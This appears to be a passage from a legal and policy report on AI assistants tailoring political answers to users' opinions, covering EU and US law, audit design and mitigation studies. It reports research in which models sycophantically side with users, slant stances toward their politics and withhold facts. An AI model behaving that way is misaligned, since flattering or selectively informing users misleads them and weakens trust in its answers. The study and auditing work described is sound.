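OpenAI has also excluded political advertisers from ChatGPT. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, disallow adverts about elections, parties, public policy and contested social issues, which would clearly include an advert against extending rent control. OpenAI also keeps other adverts out of conversations that involve political persuasion or campaigning. It can change these rules at any time, and it expects the range of permitted adverts to grow.

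OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* are more relevant to the sponsored case. Campaigns may use its services for research, internal memos and speeches that a person will deliver. They may not use them to build campaign chatbots for the public, work out which voters should get which message, or produce separate messages for different groups, even if a person reviews the messages first. These restrictions are broader than Article 18 because they would stop a party from running a chatbot that gave everyone the same argument. The party could still use another supplier or run a downloadable model itself. Neither policy covers how ChatGPT adjusts its ordinary answers to a user's politics.

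### The Digital Services Act

Article 26(3) of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, bans online platforms from showing adverts based on profiling with special category data. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the ban applies even if the platform could rely on a valid GDPR exception. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, as Facebook does, and an advert as something the platform displays in return for payment. The ban therefore does not cover an unpaid answer in a private chat, which is neither an advert nor shown on an online platform. The duty in Article 27 to explain how content is ranked and recommended also applies only to online platforms.

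The DSA's duties for the largest services are more relevant. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first such decision on an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The category covers search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

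It wasn't obvious that a service that writes answers instead of listing links counts as a search engine, although *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) had argued that the law required that reading. Some doubt remains about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many chats don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

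If Vermeulen and Lemoine are right, Article 34 is the part of EU election law that best fits political conditioning in ordinary answers. It requires the largest services to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on elections, public debate and fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable measures to reduce those risks. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to influence voters, so the paired-user test would be useful evidence here, even though it doesn't prove design under Regulation 2024/900. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks.

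Article 34 doesn't define a fair answer or forbid companies from using political opinions. OpenAI could conclude that the risk is small and cite Conlon and Schwardmann, and the Commission could cite Rathje and colleagues in response.

Article 38 requires the largest services to offer an option without profiling for each of their recommender systems, meaning software that selects or ranks information for users. For ChatGPT's search, this could mean offering sources picked without regard to the user's politics. The duty probably doesn't extend to the wording of the answer, so the model might still describe those sources in a way that suits a conservative user.

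Even so, the EDPB's advice on such options would suit a setting that turns off political conditioning. The board says platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards the one that uses profiling, and stop collecting data to profile them while the other is turned on.

Other assistants may come under the DSA through the services they belong to. In October 2025 the Commission said that large AI models could be covered if a company integrated them into a designated service, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. Google Search and X are both designated. Article 34 could therefore apply to an AI answer on Google's results page but not to an answer from the same model in the separate Gemini app.

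### The AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the distortion leads people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

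A chatbot that gave one party's supporters the wrong election date might meet this test. Tailored arguments about rent control probably wouldn't, because a regulator would have to show that they changed people's decisions and did serious harm. That would be hard to show, since tailoring added little to persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The test would be even harder to apply to sycophancy. Article 5 can cover unintended effects, but a tendency to agree with users that comes from raters' preferences doesn't look purposefully manipulative. A company would be at greater legal risk if it discovered that its assistant was withholding relevant facts from users and didn't fix it.

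Annex III of the Act also lists high-risk systems, which are legal but carry duties on documentation, human oversight and monitoring. Point 8(b) covers systems intended to influence an election, a referendum or people's voting behaviour. It excludes tools whose output voters don't see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. Intended use depends mainly on how the provider describes and markets the system, so a general assistant normally isn't high-risk under this point, even if its answers lean towards the user's politics.

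The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them for Annex III systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so whether they already bind a campaign chatbot depends on the outcome of that proposal. The Commission's guidelines on which systems are high-risk were still a draft in June 2026, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission’s new Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

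EPD (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy's response to those guidelines, gives the example of a campaign chatbot that tries to win voters' support for a candidate or policy. The rent control chatbot could still be a borderline case because point 8(b), unlike Regulation 2024/900, doesn't mention legislative or regulatory processes. If the chatbot only urged residents to write to the council, the party could argue that it wasn't trying to influence anyone's vote. That argument would fail if the chatbot also told residents which candidates to support.

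The other example in EPD's response is a voting advice application, which asks people about their political views and recommends the closest party or candidate. It has to give different answers to people with different opinions, and its users want it to. The AI Act would require its provider to document and monitor the system, but wouldn't require the provider to ignore users' stated views.

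## Free speech limits and United States law

If an American legislature copied the EU's rules on political opinions, an AI company could ask a court to strike the law down under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The company could argue that a law about its assistant's answers does this, an objection that carries much less weight in Europe. The Amendment limits governments, not companies, so users can't use it to sue over a slanted answer.

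### Whether an answer is speech, and whose

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether a language model's output is protected speech. The best-known ruling comes from *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a character on the app Character.AI. The developers asked the court to dismiss the case, comparing the app's characters to those in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, writing that the developers had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

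The judge said only that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center noted, though Courthouse News reported this as a ruling that language models are not speech. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the output. The case settled in January 2026, so no higher court will review her order. *The Listener’s First Amendment* contrasts the order with *Walters*, in which another court applied ordinary defamation law to a chatbot's output, much as if a publisher had written it. Columbia Journalism Review mentions a newer case against OpenAI, still at an early stage.

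*Garcia* is a weak guide to how courts would treat a law on chatbots' political answers. The case concerned harm to a child and the design of a product, whereas American courts protect political speech more strongly than almost any other kind. A judge who hesitates to treat a chatbot's role-play as protected speech might still protect its account of rent control.

Several people could claim a chatbot's output as their own speech. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) argues that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data, set alignment objectives and design guardrails, and that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. In *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, Lyons (2026) also concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in *Garcia*, gives the most persuasive reason for protection,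 which is that a government could otherwise ban chatbots that criticise it.

Users' right to receive information helps a company most when a user has asked for an answer tailored to their politics, because a full ban would withhold that answer. When an assistant guesses that a user is conservative and slants its answer without being asked, the same right could support either the company or the restriction, since the user might have preferred to hear both arguments. When a party sponsors the message, it can claim the message as its own speech, which is probably the strongest claim of the three.

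### What *Moody* protects

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media companies could moderate posts. Texas barred them from removing, demoting or labelling a post because of its viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court sent the cases over both laws back to the lower courts, without striking down either law, because those courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage, because choosing and ranking other people's posts under a company's own standards is a form of expression.

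The platforms in *Moody* were applying content standards that people had written, so the ruling may not extend to an AI system's answers, even though writing a whole answer might seem more expressive than arranging other people's words. In a footnote, the majority declined to address feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". Justice Barrett wrote in a concurrence, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, that if people decide to remove posts that promote a candidate, the First Amendment protects their decision even when an algorithm does the deleting. She thought the analysis might be different for an algorithm that just gives users whatever it predicts they will like, and she asked whether a company that leaves the judgment to an AI tool has made an expressive choice at all.

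Much political conditioning could fall into this gap. When an assistant argues against rent control because its training rewarded agreeing with users, nobody at the company may have chosen that message, and the message may even contradict the company's published policy. The company could answer that it chose to train an agreeable assistant, the kind of decision Barthold has in mind, but choosing to please users doesn't express a view on housing.

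The First Amendment may therefore protect a developer more when it slants answers deliberately than when it does so by accident. A legislature would then have more freedom to regulate unintended sycophancy than to regulate deliberate attempts to influence voters, although many people would worry more about the latter.

A later case shows how the gap might help a state. California restricts feeds that use minors' data to recommend posts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), a federal appeals court left most of that law in place while the case continued, partly because whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how it works. An AI company might likewise have to show how its assistant tailors its answers, which it may not want to do in public.

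The Texas law in *Moody* also bars platforms from discriminating against *users* for their viewpoints, even viewpoints they expressed elsewhere. This provision is closer to political conditioning, but the Supreme Court did not consider it because the appeals court had not focused on it.

### *303 Creative* and equal treatment

A company could also rely on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the nearest American equivalent of the *Ashers* bakery case. Lorie Smith, a designer in Colorado, wanted to make wedding websites, but not for same-sex weddings. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make her create expressive designs conveying messages she disagreed with.

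Colorado and Smith had agreed that the websites would be Smith's own expressive work and that she would serve gay clients on other projects, so the Court didn't have to say how judges should separate expressive services from ordinary ones. An AI company would have to prove the equivalent facts about its own service. Smith, like the bakers in *Ashers*, also objected to the message itself. A company can't easily make that objection if its assistant gives the same message to other users.

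The ruling would better protect an assistant that refuses the same request from everyone. The ruling could also limit the few local laws that protect political affiliation. A city could probably stop a company from closing Republicans' accounts, but it would have more trouble controlling what the assistant tells them.

### How strong a reason the government would need

If answers are speech, courts must decide whether the law regulates their content. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law is content-based if it singles out speech because of its topic or message. A ban on tailoring "answers about politics" does this. A legislature could instead ban any change in an answer caused by the user's political opinions, whether or not the question is political. This rule depends on how the company uses information about the user, but an inspector would still have to compare what two answers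 say. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National* (2022), the Court held that a rule isn't content-based merely because officials have to read a sign to apply it, so a carefully worded rule has some chance of counting as content-neutral.

A content-based law normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws pass this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression and not burden much more speech than necessary.

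The interest a state asserts can decide the case under either test. Texas wanted to correct the mix of views on large platforms, and the Supreme Court held that this aim failed even intermediate scrutiny. A state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". The great influence of a few companies did not change the result, since the Court had rejected the same argument about newspapers in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), when Florida tried to give candidates a right to reply to criticism. Relying on two of the main arguments for restricting political conditioning, that citizens need shared facts and that a few developers have too much power, would therefore be risky in an American court.

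Privacy is a safer justification, but it has limits too. Vermont barred drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records to market drugs to those doctors. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck the law down because it singled out marketing and the companies that did it. A ban on using voters' opinions to tailor arguments would be uncomfortably similar to that law. But the Court suggested that it might have viewed a broad privacy law with few exceptions differently. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), it applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted the government's aim of keeping Americans' data from China as a reason to force the app's sale.

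These cases suggest that a state would do better to restrict how businesses of all kinds store people's political opinions than to regulate what an assistant says once it has them. Such a law could cover opinions the assistant has stored from earlier conversations, but not a guess it never stores.

The state would also need good evidence of harm. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's law on violent video games partly because the state's research showed only a correlation with aggression. The experiments on sycophancy assign people to chatbots at random, so they can test for causation, but their results conflict.

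A rule limited to facts is in one respect harder to defend than a broader one. If officials decide which facts an answer about rent control must contain, they are dictating content. They don't have to make that choice under a rule that only requires the same facts for everyone.

### Whether disclosure does better

A duty to inform users is more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a state can require a business to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Courts apply this lenient test mainly to commercial speech, so a company would argue that political answers fall outside it.

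The burden of having to explain decisions matters a great deal for software that writes millions of answers. The Florida and Texas laws required platforms that removed a user's post to tell the user why. One appeals court thought this would probably be too burdensome because platforms make so many decisions a day, while another thought platforms only had to expand a complaints process they already had. The Supreme Court told both courts to reconsider in light of its view that moderation is expressive.

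Requiring a single notice that stored political opinions can affect answers would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. Requiring a label on each answer explaining how the user's politics changed it would be much more vulnerable, because the company may not know how they changed it and people would dispute the description. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and extremism, since this forced them to speak about contested subjects. Requiring the assistant to show what it would have told a stranger raises a different problem, because it resembles the Florida right-of-reply law that the Supreme Court struck down, even though the second answer would also be the company's own.

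An off switch doesn't require the company to express any opinion, and it lets listeners decide what they receive. Its main weakness is that the company would have to offer a version of the assistant it might not want to. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, argues that what matters is a regulation's purpose and how enforcing it affects speech. On that approach, a switch meant to protect privacy should be easier to defend than one meant to expose users to more balanced views.

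### State privacy laws and AI laws

American privacy law gives political opinions little of the protection they have under the GDPR. By the end of 2025, twenty states had broad consumer privacy laws, and none listed political opinions as sensitive data. The states were California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Florida, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Maryland, Minnesota, Montana, Nebraska, New Hampshire, New Jersey, Oregon, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Utah and Virginia. The sensitive data listed in these laws typically include religious beliefs, health, sexual orientation and immigration status. In most of these states, a company needs consent to use sensitive data, but only the weaker rules for ordinary personal data apply to a record that someone is conservative.

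California comes closest because its list includes "religious or philosophical beliefs". As in Great Britain, a developed libertarian philosophy might qualify while an opinion on rent control would not. If a belief did qualify, Californians would have a right to limit some uses of the information, but the company wouldn't have to ask them before using it.

The ordinary privacy rules still give users some rights. California's definition of personal information covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences or attitudes, so a user there could ask to see or delete a stored political label. Many other states let people opt out of profiling for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about loans or housing. An answer about rent control is no more likely to meet that test than to meet the similar one in GDPR Article 22.

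State AI laws don't restrict conditioning answers on users' political opinions either. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Its examples of protected characteristics include race, sex and religion but not political opinion. It also bans systems whose sole purpose is to infringe constitutional rights, which is unlikely to be true of a general assistant. Neither ban would apply to an assistant that shifts its answers towards its users' political opinions because of how people rated its answers in training.

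### What federal agencies may buy

The federal government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and accurate on factual questions. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

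The order concerns a slant built into the model and does not address whether a conservative and a progressive must get the same answer. Its exception for judgments that the user prompts would cover a request for the conservative reading. A company might try to extend the exception to an opinion the system remembers, but a letter to a newspaper months ago is hardly a prompt for today's answer. If the slant is a by-product of training, the developer may not have encoded it intentionally.

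The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December 2025. It requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors must at least supply their usage policy, summary documents about the model, user guides and a way to report biased output. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. These could include a paired-user test, but the memo doesn't require one or mention answers that vary by user. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

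The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, has since moved away from the order's language. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to follow the two principles, and its June draft required them to "ensure" compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). After receiving more than 75 comments, GSA dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The final clause asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity on factual questions. It took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract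 Clause* (2026).

The government can still test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The word "unsolicited" could distinguish answers tailored to a user's politics at the user's request from those tailored to remembered or inferred opinions. But the clause doesn't call for comparisons between users, and a test on a new account wouldn't reveal a slant that depends on memory.

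The Constitution also limits how far the government can use contracts to influence the assistants that people outside government use. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding conditions to control what recipients say outside the programme it funds. An agency can therefore require a neutral model for its own staff, but it would have a much weaker legal case for demanding the same of the public version.

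### The European test

Free speech rights also limit such a restriction in Europe. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU Charter both protect the freedom to receive and impart information and ideas. Companies can rely on Article 10, so a developer could challenge a restriction without first proving that software has rights. A user could also complain of losing access to an answer.

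Under the Convention, a restriction must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition requires a pressing social need and a proportionate response. Article 52 of the Charter sets a similar test and adds that a restriction must leave the essence of the right intact. Courts can therefore weigh speech against data protection or equal treatment, instead of assuming from the start that a content-based law is almost certainly invalid.

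Courts outside the United States may accept political balance as a legitimate aim. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights upheld Moldova's decision to withdraw a television channel's licence for repeatedly breaking a rule that required balanced political coverage. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), it upheld, by nine votes to eight, a British ban on paid political adverts on television and radio. Both cases concerned broadcasting, and in the second the court thought broadcast media had a more immediate and powerful effect than the internet. A government would have to show that private conversations with an assistant deserve similar treatment.

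These are the probable results for the four candidate rules, assuming that American courts treat the answers as speech.

| Rule | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Very likely to fail | Likely to fail for answers users ask for |
| Ban unless the user asks | Doubtful; better as a general privacy rule | Likely to survive if the law defines a request clearly |
| Ban limited to facts and willingness to answer | Likely to fail if officials choose the facts | Could survive if it only requires the same facts for everyone |
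| Disclosure with an off switch | Best chance, if the notice is short and factual | Likely to survive |

The full ban would be hard to justify under European law because a less restrictive rule is available. A legislature could require users' consent, which would protect them from unwanted profiling while still allowing tailored answers for people who ask for them. A law that simply required assistants to be "neutral" could fail before a court even considered alternatives, since a company must be able to foresee what the law requires of it.

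## Measuring and reducing political conditioning

A rule that requires the same facts or the same answer for everyone needs to define "the same". An assistant rarely answers a question twice in identical words, so a difference between two answers is weak evidence of political conditioning. A better test compares the distribution of answers, meaning how often each kind of answer comes up over many conversations. The rule would then require the distribution for a given question to be the same whatever the user's politics.

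### The standard in symbols

In Timoneda's notation, an assistant meets this standard if

π(e, s, τ | u, t) = π(e, s, τ | t) for every u.

Here π is the probability of each possible answer, and the vertical bar means "given". As before, e is engagement, s is stance, and τ is what an answer conveys without taking a position. The user's politics is u and the topic is t. A law would have to narrow t to the exact question. The equation holds if knowing the user's politics wouldn't help anyone predict the answer.

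Timoneda uses the equation to describe one end of a range, not to set a passing threshold, so a legislature would have to decide how large a difference to tolerate. The legislature could also apply the equation to engagement alone. A rule about facts would need an extra measure, because the equation doesn't represent which facts an answer includes. An auditor could use a checklist to record whether each answer mentions that rent control keeps tenants in their homes and that it may discourage building. If the law allows tailoring on request, the request counts as part of the question.

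An average slant can't show whether an assistant meets the standard, because opposite answers to the two sides can cancel out. The average can also change with the mix of users, even if the assistant behaves the same way. Suppose an auditor scores answers about extending rent control from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly for), and answers to conservatives score 2 while answers to progressives score 8. With equal numbers of each, the average is 5, which looks neutral. If conservatives then grow to 70 percent of users, the average falls to 3.8.

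Comparing group averages is better but still not enough. An assistant might always give conservatives a 5, and give progressives a 0 half the time and a 10 the other half. Both groups average 5, but only the conservatives can count on a moderate answer.

### Running a paired-user test

The auditor starts by writing scripts that differ only in the user's politics. Timoneda's users send seven messages before the test question, then follow it with two requests for a clear answer. Neither the question nor the requests hint at the answer the user wants. Fixed scripts make the conversation a little stilted, because the user can't respond to what the assistant wrote. But if the users improvised, the conversations could differ for reasons unrelated to politics.

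Software then picks a script at random for each new conversation. Without this step, an auditor might run the conservative scripts on Monday and the progressive ones on Tuesday, and mistake the effects of an overnight update for political conditioning. Each conversation also needs a fresh account or an empty memory. To test whether remembered opinions affect answers, the auditor would instead state an opinion in one chat and ask about rent control in a later one.

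The test also needs users with no stated politics. Timoneda's baseline users open with the test question, so their conversations are shorter as well as less political. An undecided user who chats for just as long without taking a side is a fairer comparison. Models may not treat even that user as neutral, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that models infer an unidentified asker is a researcher who wants a Democratic answer. The models often cited the multiple-choice format as evidence, so ordinary phrasing should help. For a legal test, comparing conservatives directly with progressives is safer because it doesn't require a neutral user.

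Next, judges classify the answers. Timoneda's judges separated answers that gave a view, declined to give one, or presented one side as correct. The last group matters because an assistant could tell conservatives it is a settled fact that rent control reduces building, without offering an opinion.

Studies have to include refusals in their results, because the users who get an answer may not be typical. On abortion, Claude's stance moved 0.30 points towards the user for each step along Timoneda's five-step political scale. But the true figure could be from -2.55 to 2.59, depending on what the refused answers would have contained. For GPT, which rarely refused, the range was only 0.32 to 1.08.

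Using several AI judges from different developers and hiding the user's messages from them helps, but the judges can still make the same mistakes. Timoneda's two judges agreed on 93.9 percent of answers, and their scores matched each other more closely than they matched a human coder's. Fu and colleagues used three judges, which ranked the models' usual leanings almost identically (correlations of at least 0.91) but agreed much less on how far answers shifted when users gave both a label and an opinion (0.38 to 0.76). This lower agreement is worrying because a legal test would depend on the shift. People from both parties should therefore score a random sample of answers from every group.

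After the test answer, the auditor asks the assistant to guess the user's politics. Asking earlier could influence that answer. If the assistant never noticed that the user was conservative, equal answers are little evidence of how it treats people it recognises as conservative.

### How many conversations an auditor needs

Auditors usually accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5 percent significance) and want an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of a given size (80 percent power). If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of two groups that get an answer, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number of conversations per group is approximately

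n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

In the normal distribution, 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. Suppose an assistant answers 35 percent of conservatives and 5 percent of everyone else, close to what Timoneda found for Claude on abortion. The top of the fraction is then about 2.40 and the bottom is 0.30², or 0.09, so the auditor needs 27 conversations per group. If the answer rates are 55 and 45 percent, the top is about 3.91 and the bottom is 0.01, so the auditor needs 392 conversations per group.

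| What the auditor wants to show | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| Answer rates of 35% and 5% differ | 27 |
| Answer rates of 55% and 45% differ | 392 |
| The same 10-point gap, testing ten questions at once | 665 |
| Two rates near 50% are less than 10 points apart | 429 |

The number rises for ten questions because ten separate tests at 5 percent significance have a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so each test needs a stricter threshold. The last row matters most to a company that wants to prove it complies. A tiny audit will nearly always fail to find a difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. The figure of 429 assumes the two rates are in fact equal.

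These numbers are minimums. The formula is rough when one group gets very few answers, and a standard correction raises 27 to 34. Answers from the same conversation also tend to resemble each other, so three of them don't count as three independent observations.

Timoneda first planned three conversations per group and raised this to 50 before the main analysis. That is enough to detect a gap of 30 points, but a test of that size would detect the gap between 55 and 45 percent only about one time in six.

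Differences in stance can take even more conversations to measure when an assistant rarely takes a position. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 1-point gap between groups takes 63 scored answers per group. If the assistant takes a position in 8 percent of conversations, collecting those answers takes about 790 conversations per group.

### Separating politics from dialect and location

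A test script meant to vary only the user's politics can accidentally vary other things. If the conservative user writes in a Southern American dialect and the progressive user writes like a university lecturer, the assistant may be responding to dialect or apparent education. If the script also gives the users different locations, the assistant may correctly give them different answers about local rent laws.

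Fu and colleagues took care to keep personal details out of the opinions they wrote for their users. They banned references to religion, occupation, age group and place, then searched all 900 texts for words that revealed who the user was. But one of their political labels described its group as "predominantly non-Hispanic White" and older, so a model could have been responding to race or age as well as politics. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that such details made little difference on their own, which makes this less of a concern.

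The usual solution is to combine every political view with every dialect and location. Half of the conservatives and half of the progressives would write in the Southern dialect, and both groups would connect from the same cities. Any remaining difference between the answers the groups get can then come only from politics or chance.

But this can hide part of what a regulator wants to find, because outside the test, dialect and place are clues to politics, and an assistant may use them to guess how someone votes. An auditor should therefore follow the first test, which can identify politics as the cause, with a second that uses realistic combinations of clues and gives a better idea of what actual users experience.

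### What the companies test and promise

OpenAI and Anthropic both evaluate their models for political bias, mainly by varying the question rather than the user. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics. One neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, and the strongly conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded". Another OpenAI model grades each answer on whether it dismisses the user's view, amplifies the user's slant, offers personal opinions, covers one side more than the other or refuses without good reason.

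OpenAI reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30 percent lower than its earlier models' scores. Strongly worded liberal questions biased answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. OpenAI also wrote that objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant", which sounds much like the standard above.

This evaluation captures part of the inferred case, since loaded wording is a clue to the user's politics. But the five versions ask for different things, so even perfect answers would differ. The grader also scores each answer separately, so an assistant could score well on every answer while consistently giving conservatives slightly more facts about housing supply. OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show political bias has the same weakness. It also counts every response, including those unrelated to politics.

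Anthropic's evaluation, as Timoneda describes it, uses paired prompts to request opposing positions from Claude, such as one essay for extending rent control and one against. This is a good test of the requested case, because it shows whether people on both sides get equal help. But Claude could write two equally good essays and still give conservatives and progressives different verdicts when they ask the same question.

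Both companies could adapt their existing tests with little extra work by keeping only the neutral questions and putting a political conversation or a stored memory before each one. With OpenAI's 100 topics, running four conversations per topic for each political group would give 400 conversations per group. That is roughly enough to detect an overall gap of 10 points in answer rates, but not a gap on any single topic.

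The companies also publish rules for their models. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks instructions by authority. Defaults at the lowest level, called guidelines, can be overridden by "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history". For example, a request to talk like a pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

The level of a rule therefore matters a great deal for political conditioning. If political balance were only a guideline, a stored note that the user is conservative could override it, even if the user hadn't asked for tailored answers. Only explicit instructions can override defaults at the next level up, so that level would suit a ban on tailoring answers unless the user asks for it.

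In July 2026, Timoneda found no rule on inferred politics in the December 2025 version of the Model Spec or in Anthropic's post on political even-handedness. These two documents did not include Claude's constitution, which is a separate document on how Claude should behave. OpenAI revised the Model Spec again in August 2026. The summary of changes in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, but not politics. A written rule would not replace testing, because OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

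### Deleting the label or telling the model to ignore it

The simplest way to prevent a model from conditioning answers on remembered political opinions is to keep those opinions out of its memory. If the text the model receives contains nothing from the old letter to the newspaper, the letter can't affect the answer. It is less certain how much political conditioning this prevents in practice, and no published experiment appears to measure it.

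A model could still guess that a user is conservative from other clues after the label "conservative" is deleted. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all users are conservative, and that conservatives are three times as likely as others to ask about hunting licences and four times as likely to write "death tax". If the two clues are independent, the odds that someone who does both is conservative are 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, or about 92 percent. The same arithmetic applies to any set of clues. A filter that removed every clue would also remove much of what makes memory useful, such as the user's city, job and hobbies. It would also have to detect political opinions in order to delete them, so the company would still process sensitive data, if only briefly.

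Developers could instead tell the model to ignore the user's politics. Instructions can change a model's average slant, but making it ignore a particular fact seems to be harder. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which a small change to the prompt moved many models to a more neutral stance that more users trusted.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested how much a person's race and gender affect a model's decisions. They asked GPT-4.1 and a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, once with the person's race and gender included and once with both removed. They then measured how far the odds of "yes" moved. For GPT-4.1, the average change was 3.85 on a logarithmic scale,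 equivalent to multiplying or dividing the odds by about 47.

Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender increased the average change to 4.64. Asking it what it would have decided without knowing them increased the change to 9.24. The instructions reduced favouritism towards some groups on average, so a regulator who looked only at group averages would have thought they were helping, but they moved individual decisions further from the answer the model gave when it didn't know race or gender.

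Christian and Mazor also wrote 60 personal disputes, such as roommates arguing over dishes, and changed only which side the user was on. Both models strongly favoured the user. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's favouritism without ending it, but telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other person. The political equivalent, an assistant that argues for rent control because the user is conservative, would also violate the standard.

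None of these tests involved politics, and both models are now old. Newer models may be better at following such instructions. Christian and Mazor doubt that greater capability will solve the problem, since a more capable model has to predict the behaviour of an equally capable copy of itself. But they also cite research in which extra training made models better at predicting their own answers, so the question is open.

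### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Christian and Mazor's alternative, self-blinding, has the model send the question, without the biasing details, to a fresh copy of itself. The model reads the copy's answer before replying to the user, so it doesn't have to imagine what it would say without those details. For rent control, the copy might receive only "Should the city extend rent control?"

This worked better than any instruction. On race and gender, both models mostly accepted the copy's decision, and neither significantly favoured any group any longer. In the personal disputes, GPT-4.1 followed the copy 79 percent of the time. It did so more often when the copy sided with the user (83 percent) than when it didn't (76 percent), so some favouritism remained. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, which may be too strong, since the model could still see which side was the user's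 and may simply have still been influenced by it.

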